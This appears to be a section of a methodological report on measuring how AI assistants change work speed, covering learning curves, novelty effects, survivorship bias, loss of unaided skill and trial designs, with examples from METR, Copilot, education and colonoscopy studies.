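The ten developers who took part in both of METR's trials had several more months between them to get used to AI tools. That practice may explain some of their change from a slowdown to an apparent speedup, but the data cannot separate its effect from the effects of better models and of the tasks that developers held back. Trials of new tools often have this problem, because people change as they use the tool.

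Two of these changes usually bias a short trial in opposite directions. Someone new to an assistant does not yet know how much background to give it or what its mistakes look like, so the trial understates the lasting effect. Early enthusiasm makes the trial overstate that effect, because for a few weeks she may work harder with the assistant than she will once it is routine. Both biases are part of the term A(t) − A(∞) in the error identity.

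Time spent playing with a new tool slows inexperienced users further. Specialists expect inexperience to hide some of the tool's benefit. One specialist at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably gain little from AI on a task, but might succeed after six months of learning about it.

### A learning curve in numbers

When people repeat a task, their times usually fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists often describe this with the power law of practice:

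T(k) = A + B · k^(−α).

T(k) is the time the k-th task takes, A is the time it would take after unlimited practice, B is the extra time a beginner needs on the first task, and α sets how quickly that extra time shrinks. Newell and Rosenbloom, who popularized the law in 1981, fitted it to skills as different as reading inverted text and operating a cigar-making machine.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. If A is 80 minutes, B is 30 minutes and α is 0.5, the k-th task with AI takes 80 + 30/√k minutes.

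| Task done with AI | Minutes | Time change |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 110 | +10% |
| 2nd | 101.2 | +1% |
| 3rd | 97.3 | −3% |
| 10th | 89.5 | −11% |
| 25th | 86 | −14% |
| 100th | 83 | −17% |
| After unlimited practice | 80 | −20% |

The developer breaks even when 30/√k equals 20, at k = 2.25, so the third task is the first on which AI saves time. A trial of ten AI tasks would measure an average of about 95 minutes, a change of −5%. This is a quarter of the lasting effect, and the learning error is about +0.17 on the log scale. A longer trial reduces this error slowly, because halving the remaining extra time takes four times as much practice. Even over 100 tasks, the average change in time would be only −14%.

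Earlier experience moves a person along the learning curve. If the developer had already done 24 tasks with the tool, her first task in the trial would be her 25th and would take 86 minutes. Two trials of the same tool can therefore get different results just because one recruited more experienced users.

When such a curve is fitted to a short trial, the estimate of the lasting effect depends heavily on the formula. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in *The power law repealed* (2000) that an exponential curve, which levels off sooner, describes individual learners better than a power law. In the example, the exponential curve 89 + 21·e^(−(k−1)/2) stays within two minutes of the power law on each of the first ten tasks, but it levels off at 89 minutes, for a lasting saving of 11% instead of 20%. Real task times vary far too much for ten tasks to show which curve is right.

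Both formulas also assume that the person repeats one kind of task with an unchanging tool and can tell how well each attempt went. But research tasks vary, and companies replace their models every few months. Feedback is also poor. The developers in METR's first trial did not notice that AI was slowing them down. People who cannot tell which uses of AI waste time may practise for a long while without learning to avoid them.

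### How enthusiasm can hide learning

Suppose the same developer also starts out enthusiastic. Her enthusiasm cuts 15 minutes from the first task, and this effect halves every three tasks. The first task then takes 95 minutes and the second takes 89. The third through tenth each take between 87 and 88 minutes, because her fading enthusiasm and growing skill almost exactly offset each other.

The developer is still learning after her second task, and her 100th will take 83 minutes. But an analyst who looked for a trend after the second task would find none, and might conclude that the saving had settled at about 12%. A level stretch of data can mean that nothing is changing or that two changes are cancelling each other out. These numbers are invented, but the evidence on AI assistants contains several similar level stretches.

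### The learning analysis in METR's first trial

Only 44% of the developers in METR's 2025 trial had used Cursor before. In the initial training, Becker and colleagues checked that each developer could prompt Cursor to edit files in their own project, accept the changes and undo them. They also gave the developers feedback during the study.

The researchers then looked for signs that inexperience had caused the slowdown. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who had not, and earlier experience with GitHub Copilot or chatbots made no visible difference. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did barely changed the result. An unfamiliar editor did not explain the slowdown either, since developers who used comparable editors with and without AI were still slowed by 24%.

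The analysis is evidence against a few clumsy hours at the start having caused the whole slowdown, but much weaker evidence against gradual learning. The 16 developers completed 136 AI tasks, an average of 8.5 each, so leaving out the first eight removes most of the data and keeps only the developers with the longest task lists. In the power-law example, the first eight tasks average 96 minutes and the fifth to eighth average 92, so leaving out the first four would change the result by between four and five percentage points. METR's main estimate had a confidence interval 37 points wide, so learning at this rate could easily have gone undetected.

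Becker and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how many hours the developer had spent with Cursor, counting both hours before the study and hours on AI tasks during it. They saw no clear trend over the first 50 hours. But the trial's averages imply that each developer spent only about 19 hours on AI tasks, so a typical newcomer would have finished the study well short of 50 hours. Comparing tasks at ten hours with tasks at 40 therefore largely means comparing different people working on different projects.

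Only one developer in the original analysis had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and they took about 25% less time with AI. The paper suggested that Cursor might have a high skill ceiling, with large gains coming only after long practice. After publication, a second developer corrected their self-reported experience to more than 100 hours of Cursor use before the study. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks changes the estimated time saving for developers with more than 50 hours from about 25% to roughly zero.

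### The dispute over experience

Many readers of the trial thought its participants were too new to the tool. When Becker and colleagues published their results, the programmer Simon Willison argued on his blog that AI-assisted programming has a much steeper learning curve than most people expect. He pointed out that more than half of the developers had never used Cursor, and that one of the best results came from someone with the most experience of it. In his view, the trial mainly showed that people slow down while they fit a new tool into their existing way of working. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, an article in a newsletter for software engineers, reported a 38% gain for the same developer but warned that one person can't represent all 16 participants.

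Nate Rush, who co-authored the trial, replied to Willison that inexperience does not explain why METR's result was different, because some earlier studies had found that AI saved time for developers with no more experience of their tools than METR's had. He also noted that more than 90% of METR's developers had prompted language models before, and that prompting was the only skill most outside reviewers had worried about before the results came in. Most of the developers already used VSCode, which Cursor closely resembles. The forecasters knew how experienced the developers were and still expected a large time saving. Rush added that long experience with AI might make people slower without it, which would also make the tool look better.

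The comparison with earlier studies is Rush's best argument, but it works only if different kinds of work require the same skill with the tool. A newcomer who knows little about where the assistant fails can still accept its suggestions for a small web server, as in Peng and colleagues' Copilot experiment, but may struggle in a project with a million lines of code and unwritten rules. METR's developers were also experts in their own projects, so the trial compared a way of working they had practised for years with one that was new to many of them. The forecasts show only that experts did not expect a steep learning curve, and those experts were also wrong about the trial's result.

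Developers had something to learn about when to use AI. According to Becker and colleagues, they accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the code and doing it by hand. Someone who could predict such failures would save much of that time. Developers were always free not to use AI, so a person who knew exactly when it helped should have been no slower when AI was allowed than when it wasn't. However, the low acceptance rate also reflects the models' errors, which users cannot remove through practice.

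Small habits may matter too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes losing much of AI's benefit over the years by browsing other sites long after a prompt had finished, though less so during the trial. The developer learned only after the study that Cursor could ring a bell when it was done. The developer had also kept correcting the same small breaches of coding style, many of which stored instructions could have prevented. Both remedies are easy, but people can use the tool without discovering them. This fits the possibility, which Rush accepted, that some skills emerge only after hundreds of hours.

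The single developer with more than 50 hours of experience could not have settled whether experience with the tool makes developers faster. A quarter of the 16 developers worked faster with AI, so even if experience made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the most experienced developer would be one of them. After the correction, one of the two most experienced developers was faster and the other slower, a split that would occur 40% of the time if experience were irrelevant. The split does not refute the learning-curve explanation either, because two developers can differ in their projects, their tasks and their luck.

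### Workplace rollouts over several months

Companies that introduce an assistant to thousands of workers can follow them for longer than most trials do. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model, suggested replies to customers, and 1,636 of the agents received it at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared changes in each agent's work with changes among agents who did not yet have the tool. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, equivalent to 13% less time per problem.

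The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed level to the end of the data. This looks like a short learning curve with no visible fading. The curve may have been short because the tool required little skill. Agents took a three-hour course, after which suggestions appeared automatically in the chat for them to use or ignore. A researcher with an AI coding agent has to decide what to ask for, how to describe it and how to test the result, and could take much longer to reach a steady level of performance.

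The share of suggestions that agents followed also kept changing. It averaged 38% overall. The third of agents who followed the fewest began below 20% but raised their rate by more than half within five months. Individual agents' rates rose over time, so the increase was not simply due to doubters leaving. The researchers thought that sceptical agents were coming to value the advice.

If following more suggestions makes agents faster, the overall gain should have kept growing as they followed more. The agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained nearly 25%, against 10% for those who followed the fewest, but that comparison is not randomized, and perhaps the agents who found the advice most useful followed more of it. Agents may also have accepted the later suggestions for convenience. The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as the others, although they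 gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Fading enthusiasm could also have offset a growing benefit, but the data contain no measure of effort to test this.

The rollout helps separate users' learning from improvements to the tool. Agents who joined later received a more recently updated version, but they gained about as much in their first month as earlier groups did. Updates therefore probably did not cause the small rise between the first and second months.

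The longest randomized evidence on programmers comes from three trials of GitHub Copilot, which ran for two to eight months at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses these trials and reports the 26% increase in completed tasks.

A trial can last much longer than its participants have used the tool. Microsoft's experiment ran for nearly eight months, from September 2022 to April 2023, but only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. After two reminder emails in February, the share reached 42.5% within two weeks. The control group gained access in April. The analysis gives more weight to the weeks in which the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot, such as those in March. Microsoft's estimated 27% increase therefore depends heavily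 on people who had used the tool for a few weeks.

At Accenture, training and encouragement from managers brought adoption above 60% within two months, and the control group did not get Copilot until December 2023, about five months after the start. The delay gave users more time to learn, but with 320 developers, the estimated 18% increase had a standard error of 19 points. At the manufacturer, some teams received Copilot only six weeks before others. With estimates this imprecise and other differences between the companies, comparing the three results cannot show whether longer exposure brings larger gains.

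Cui and colleagues tested whether the effect changed with exposure. Comparisons of developers before and after they adopted Copilot suggest that the gain may grow over time, as it would if developers were learning to use the tool, but the estimates that rely only on random assignment are too imprecise to confirm this. The before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence because developers chose when to start, and Copilot itself may have improved during those months.

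Cui and colleagues counted every developer who had tried Copilot as an adopter, even after they stopped using it. If many developers tried it out of curiosity and then gave it up, the measured effect of adoption would shrink over time. Counting only current users would hide that decline.

### When satisfied users stay

Usage data often show that people who have used a tool for longer do better with it or like it more. This can happen without anyone learning anything, because people who get little from the tool stop using it. The Pragmatic Engineer reported this pattern from a survey of about 200 engineers. Those who had used AI tools for less than six months were more negative about them, but some engineers had tried the tools, been disappointed and stopped. Those who stopped would not appear among the long-term users, even if more practice might have helped them.

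Suppose AI cuts working time by 30% for 50 new users and lengthens it by 10% for another 50, an average change of −10%. Six months later, 40 of the first group still use the tool, but only 15 of the second do. Nobody's speed has changed, yet the average among the remaining users is −19%. An analyst who compared new users with experienced ones would see the saving nearly double.

Following the same people over time removes part of this problem, but only if the analysis includes those who stop using the tool. The results can still mislead when different kinds of people adopt at different rates. At Microsoft, 82% of the developers who had joined the company more recently adopted Copilot, compared with 72% of the longer-serving ones, and less experienced developers gained more from it. If the people who gain most start earliest, they will make up more of the long-exposure group, and the effect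 will seem to grow with practice.

Staff turnover can produce a similar pattern. In the customer-support study, new agents who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour by the end of two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. Call centres commonly lose about 60% of their agents in a year, so those who remain after eight months may be better than those who started. The curves also don't separate learning to use the assistant from learning the job, which the assistant may itself teach.

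In trials that take AI away for some tasks, selection works in the opposite direction, because the users who refuse to take part are the satisfied ones. Experienced users who gain a great deal are then missing from the data, so learning appears to help less than it does.

Comparing returning and new developers in METR's second trial can't fill this gap, because those new to the study may already have used AI tools.

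### Novelty in classrooms and online experiments

Education researchers have debated novelty effects for decades, because each new medium, from film to the computer, seemed at first to improve teaching. In 1983, educational psychologist Richard Clark argued that students often try harder with an unfamiliar medium and then lose interest. He drew on a review from the same year, by Kulik, Bangert and Williams, of computer-based teaching in secondary schools. In studies lasting four weeks or less, students taught with computers scored 0.56 standard deviations higher in exams than those taught conventionally. The advantage was 0.30 in studies of five to eight weeks and 0.20 in longer ones.

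A drop of nearly two-thirds is consistent with fading novelty, and it is large enough to matter for any trial that lasts a month. But the review compared different studies rather than following the same students over time. Short studies tend to cover a narrow topic and test it straight away, which could make any teaching method look more effective. Researchers can also control a four-week course more closely than a whole term. If small, short studies are published mainly when their results are impressive, publication bias would also exaggerate the early advantage. The figures are therefore better read as an upper limit on novelty's contribution than as a measurement of it.

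Online experiments can measure the effect of exposure more directly, because companies can randomly assign millions of people. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how Google users' reactions to advertisements change with experience. Users learn to ignore advertisements if they keep seeing poor ones, and to look at them more if they see useful ones. Counting clicks for a few days does not capture this learning.

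To measure the effect of earlier exposure, the researchers compared people who had seen a changed page every day with people seeing it for the first time. Both groups saw the same page on the same day, so seasons and other changes to the product affected them equally, and any difference in clicks had to come from earlier exposure. That difference combines whatever people had learned with any loss of their initial interest, so it does not show on its own why exposure mattered.

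Their other method separates novelty from learning more cleanly. After showing two groups different pages for weeks, the researchers showed both groups the same page again. Curiosity about a new page should disappear with the page, so any remaining difference in behaviour points to something people had learned and kept. The research led Google to halve the number of advertisements in its mobile search results, because the short-term revenue gain from more advertisements concealed a long-term cost.

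This second method is hard to apply to AI assistants, because people's skill with an assistant cannot be measured once it is taken away. Removing it would instead show whether they had lost or gained unaided skill. A trial that randomizes when people start can still compare new and experienced users of the same assistant on the same day.

### Direct evidence of novelty with AI assistants

There is little evidence on whether enthusiasm for AI assistants inflates early results, and most of it is indirect. The trials described here recorded time, output or opinions. To detect a novelty effect, a trial would have to show that people tried harder at first and that this extra effort faded, while accounting for what they learned in the meantime.

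After METR's first trial, 11 of the 16 developers (69%) kept using Cursor. This is evidence against the simplest novelty explanation, in which people abandon a tool once the excitement has passed. Only seven of the 16 had used Cursor before, so at least four of those who continued were newcomers to it. But some of the others were keeping an existing habit, and three developers had brought their own subscriptions to the study. The paper also does not give the length of the follow-up, and a few weeks of continued use would be weak evidence of use over a year.

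Continued use is also a poor measure of the effect that matters for an uplift trial. A developer can open the same editor every day for a year but stop trying so hard to make its suggestions work. The benefit could then shrink while use stayed constant.

The task data from the same trial do not show a strong novelty effect in either direction. Leaving out the first AI tasks should have made the slowdown larger if early enthusiasm had sped them up, or smaller if playing with new features had wasted time. The slowdown hardly changed, but with so few tasks per developer, a moderate novelty effect would have been undetectable, and learning could have offset it.

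Users' opinions of a tool sometimes become less favorable, as they did among the participants with AI in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Those participants may have lost their initial enthusiasm, or they may have formed a more accurate view of a tool that had done little to improve their success rate. In the customer-support study, by contrast, agents relied on the assistant more as the months passed. One study involved an early chat assistant for routine support work and the other involved leading models for unfamiliar laboratory work. These settings are too different for us to predict from either how long a researcher's enthusiasm for a coding agent would last.

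## Loss of unaided skill and the shifting comparison

Practice with an assistant changes how long work takes with it. Long use may also change how long the same person takes without it, and a trial compares the two times. Becker and colleagues raised this problem when discussing the one developer in their original analysis who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours. They warned that if heavy users' unaided skills weaken, an apparent speedup may come mostly from worse work without AI. Rush said he could relate to this, and that it is hard to determine the right baseline.

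Suppose a job takes a developer 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, a time change of −20%. A year later the tool is no better and she still needs 80 minutes with it, but she now needs 115 without it. A trial would now measure a time change of −30% (80 / 115), and the speed ratio would rise from 1.25 to 1.44. In the error identity, U(t) − U* has grown from zero to 0.14, which makes the tool look better than it is.

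Weaker skills could also slow her work with the tool, because she has to check what it produces. If her times with and without AI both rose by 15%, to 92 and 115 minutes, the trial would still measure −20%. But compared with the 100 minutes she used to need without AI, the tool would save her only 8%.

Loss of unaided skill alone probably does not explain why AI appeared to slow developers down in METR's first trial and to speed up the ten who returned for the second. The estimated change in completion time with AI was +19% in the first trial and −18% for the returning developers in the second. If times with AI had stayed the same, unaided times would have had to rise by 45% (1.19 / 0.82) within about a year, among people with long experience of their projects. A smaller loss of skill could still explain part of the change.

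### Four reasons for slower unaided work

A developer working without AI may take 115 minutes on a task that might have taken her 100 had she never used it. She may have lost a skill, or never learned it because she had AI from the start. Her skills may be intact, but her habits and software may now depend on the assistant. She may also dislike working without it and put in less effort. A trial that records only times cannot distinguish these explanations, but other observations could.

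| Explanation | Unaided work before AI | Unaided test with standard equipment and pay for results | After some weeks without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | Better than now | Still worse | Recovers with practice |
| Skill never acquired | No better than now | Still worse than people who learned without AI | Improves at a learner's pace |
| Habits and setup rebuilt around AI | Better than now | Little or no loss | Recovers once the old setup is back |
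| Dislike of working without AI | Better than now | Little or no loss | May persist until incentives change |

These are tendencies, and one person can have several of these problems at once. The test must also be long enough to show a loss of skill but short enough that the participant does not relearn the skill during it.

Comparing people's unaided work before and after they start using AI can miss a failure to learn. Suppose a junior developer takes 130 minutes to do a task unaided in her first month and would take 100 after a year of working without AI. After a year of working with AI, she takes 115 minutes unaided. She has improved, but a trial at the end of the year would overstate the time AI saves by as much as it would for an expert whose unaided time had risen from 100 to 115 minutes. Only a comparison with people who learned without AI would show the problem.

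There is some evidence that developers are rebuilding their working methods around AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about work that AI had newly made possible for them. They described learning new skills with AI and writing down what they knew from experience as context and standards to guide the AI's work. A developer who has spent months writing such instructions gets much less from them on a task where AI is prohibited. The survey did not measure how fast developers worked without AI, so it shows that this explanation is plausible but not how much time it could account for.

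In the error identity, dislike of working without AI affects k_U, the change that knowing the assignment makes to unaided work, whereas the other three explanations affect U(t) − U*. The developers in METR's second trial who were reluctant to do half their work without AI could have been slower without it because of this dislike, even if they had lost no skill.

### Learning something new with AI

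The clearest evidence concerns skills that people never acquired. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before, though more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

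According to Anthropic, which supported the research, those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging. Participants without AI had run into more errors while coding and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how the library fails.

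This was a failure to learn rather than atrophy, since nobody had any skill with Trio to lose. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience. That matters for AI researchers because even senior ones have to keep learning new libraries and methods.

The quiz came straight after the tasks and tested understanding, so it does not measure how much longer someone would need for a Trio task a month later. The researchers told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which may have encouraged them to let the AI do the work.

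Some ways of using AI seemed to preserve learning. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups, three with average scores of 65% or more and three below 40%. The four people who handed all the coding to AI took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as people without AI. The two who generated code and then asked questions until they understood it scored 86%. The four who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored lowest, at 24%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

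The pilot studies also showed that it can be hard to test people without AI. In the first, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording. In a trial without such checks, people who had come to depend on AI could hide their loss of skill by using it in the test.

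*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a similar failure to learn in schools. In this randomized trial, researchers gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 students in Turkey worked with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT; GPT Tutor, which gave hints drawing on teachers' input; or their usual materials.

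Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control group, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but the gain in practice did not carry over to unaided work. The students were still learning the material, so this too was a failure to acquire skill. The trial shows only that the failure outlasted the practice session, and it provides little evidence about adults who mastered their subject years ago.

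### Lost ability or lost willingness

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure willingness separately. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, participants worked through 11 or 12 problems, and some of them were given an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and neither a skip nor a wrong answer cost them money.

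The table shows the results for the last three problems. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares solved and skipped.

| Experiment and group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, after AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| First, never had AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Second, after AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Second, never had AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |

The second experiment is more trustworthy. The first excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions therefore removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left the control group stronger. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

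In both experiments, extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap. This suggests that willingness matters, although the difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence rather than low ability, because guessing carried no penalty. But people are also more likely to skip problems they cannot do. Paying for correct answers would help separate the two, since it should reduce skipping from unwillingness more than skipping from inability.

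Fifteen minutes is too short for adults to forget how to add fractions, so this is not atrophy in the usual sense. The AI group had missed some practice and may have been annoyed to lose the help. An uplift trial that assigns AI task by task also repeatedly gives people an assistant and takes it away. If participants react the same way there, they could work more slowly on the unaided tasks even if their long-term skills are intact.

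As in the Trio experiment, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for answers. In the second fraction experiment, they solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. Participants who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. They had worked unaided, like the control group, so their higher score probably reflects existing differences between the people in the two groups. Such differences could also explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

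### Experienced doctors before and after AI

A study can show atrophy only in people who already had the skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

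The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

During the later period, the centres switched the software on or off according to the date, and doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when it was on. That was about 3 percentage points higher than unaided detection in the same months, but about 3 points lower than unaided detection before the software was introduced. Neither difference is statistically reliable, but they show how changing the comparison can reverse the conclusion about whether AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that the same decline in unaided detection may have affected control groups in earlier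 randomized trials, making the software look more useful than it was.

The fall in unaided detection may have causes other than AI, because the researchers did not randomly assign exposure to it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients off waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said a heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

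The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment cannot correct for fatigue or unrecorded differences. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as would happen if their early results were partly luck. Detection with AI was also no better than unaided detection had been in the earlier period. A change in patients or workload could explain this, because it would lower both rates in the later period, but so could a general loss of attention.

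A Norwegian study published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%.

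All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so this study was not randomized either, and changes over time could have hidden a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors' final phase came on average 17 months after their first. They might have been expected to improve with that much extra practice, but their odds of finding a polyp were almost unchanged (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). This ratio is adjusted for differences between the doctors but not between patients. AI may have done no harm, or it may have held back learning that would otherwise have taken place. For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a moderate loss.

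The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once AI is gone. If so, it is more like a habit of paying less attention than a loss of skill. It would still distort a trial that alternates between tasks with and without AI, because the participants, like the Polish doctors, keep using AI between unaided tasks.

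None of these studies measured how much slower experienced programmers or researchers become without AI, and records of ordinary AI use are unlikely to show this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such records mostly show people using skills they already have, while controlled studies that measure new skills do not cover AI use at scale. It does not claim that current evidence proves a widespread loss of learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that practice styles differed between cohorts of learners, and that established users taking up AI did not explain the difference. It did not show that AI caused the difference, and relied on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for causal evidence.

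### When lost skill is a bias and when it is a cost

Whether a decline in unaided skill makes a trial's result wrong depends on what the result is used for. A forecast of how much faster research will be than it was before AI should compare the 80 minutes in the first example with the original 100. That gives a saving of 20%, so the 30% measured in the trial is too high for this purpose. The same applies to people who never acquired the skill, except that the right comparison is with how they would have worked if they had learned without AI.

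If a company wants to know what would happen if it lost access to AI tomorrow, the trial's comparison of 80 minutes with AI to the current unaided time of 115 is the right one. Jobs would take 44% longer. Of the 35 extra minutes, 20 would come from losing the tool's help and 15 from lost skill. Using the old unaided time of 100 minutes would underestimate the disruption. If the company went without AI for months, its staff might recover some of their speed, so the trial's estimate fits the first weeks better than the long run.

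One objection is that unaided skill hardly matters if the tool is always there, and on time alone this objection is fairly strong. If AI is unavailable for a share p of the developer's jobs, her average time is 80(1 − p) + 115p minutes, which is less than the original 100 as long as p is below 57%. She could lose the tool for half of her jobs and still be slightly faster overall than before she had it.

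Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, their letter about the Polish study. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things. This is not harmful in itself, but becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills people need if the tool is missing or misleading. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, which would also show whether a growing gap between the two came from better aided work or worse unaided work.

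The objection is weaker when people need the skill to supervise the tool. Shen and Tamkin found the largest deficit in debugging, which programmers need in order to notice when AI-written code is wrong. A researcher who has lost that ability, or never had it, may finish just as quickly with AI but pass on more errors. A trial that records only completion time would not detect the extra errors, even with the right baseline.

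## Trial designs that separate the effects

An ordinary uplift trial produces one number, and learning, enthusiasm, expectations and lost skill can all change it. To tell these effects apart, researchers need extra comparisons, such as another group, another test or another starting date. Each comparison requires more money or participants, so it matters which term of the error identity it measures.

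### Two trials of one tool with opposite results

Suppose a job takes researchers 100 minutes without AI. With a new assistant, it takes them 110 minutes in the first week and 80 once they are used to it. After a year of relying on the assistant, they need 115 minutes without it.

| Comparison | Minutes | Time change |
|---|---|---|
| First week: the same people with and without AI | 110 / 100 | +10% |
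| After a year: the same people with and without AI | 80 / 115 | −30% |
| After a year: AI users and people who never had AI | 80 / 100 | −20% |

The tool appears to slow people down in the first-week trial, and the trial after a year overstates the lasting saving by half. On the log scale, the first-week trial's error is +0.32, all from the learning curve, and the later trial's error is −0.14, all from skill atrophy. Recruiting more people would not correct either error, and averaging the two results gives −10%, which is also wrong.

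Adding a group that works without AI all year recovers the −20%. If a year's experience of the work had sped this group up to 95 minutes, 95 would be the right comparison, because the AI users would have gained that experience too. Researchers could instead time everyone before they get the tool, but then anything else that changes during the year affects the result, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy study.

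### A group without AI, and tests without AI

The group without AI measures U*, the last quantity needed to calculate the lasting effect. Its main problem is that people drop out or refuse to join. Higher pay would help, and researchers can ask in advance how much is needed. METR (2026) asked technical workers in a survey how much they would have to be paid to give up AI tools, a measure called willingness to accept. The question was hypothetical, so the amount people would actually require could be higher or lower.

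Members of the control group may also use AI secretly. If a fifth of them work at the AI users' speed, the group averages 96 minutes instead of 100, and the measured saving falls from 20% to 17%. The specialists Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested lending people restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network and keeping the two groups physically apart. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, so that people could admit to using AI without penalty and analysts could exclude their data. Paskov and colleagues note that rewarding good performance makes a trial more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

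Periodic tests without AI measure U(t), the unaided performance of people who normally use it. In the example, comparing their 115 minutes after a year with the 100 minutes of the group without AI isolates the atrophy term. Participants need their familiar non-AI software and a reason to try hard, or the test will also measure dislike of unaided work. The tests also give participants practice, so frequent testing could prevent some of the loss it is meant to measure. Testing a random half of the AI users every three months and the rest only at the end would show whether this happens.

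Detecting a loss of skill takes more people than detecting the saving from AI. For an 80% chance of finding a difference of Δ in mean log time at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16σ² / Δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of log time between people. If σ is 0.5, finding a 20% saving (Δ = 0.22) takes about 80 people per group. Finding a rise from 100 to 115 minutes in unaided time (Δ = 0.14) takes about 205. Timing everyone on similar work before the trial would halve both numbers if those times had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones. Even then, the atrophy comparison would need about 200 people in total, and the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110.

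### Starting further along the learning curve

In a run-in, participants practise with the tool until they reach a set standard before the trial begins. The trial compares trained users with people working without AI, which shrinks the learning term A(t) − A(∞). Some of the novelty will also have worn off by then.

Under the power law used earlier, the k-th task with the tool takes 80 + 30/√k minutes, so 24 practice tasks reduce a participant's time per task from 110 minutes to 86. The first measured effect on task time is then −14% instead of +10%. The practice takes about 36 hours per person, which would cost about $5,400 at the hourly rate METR paid in its first trial and $1,800 at the rate in its second.

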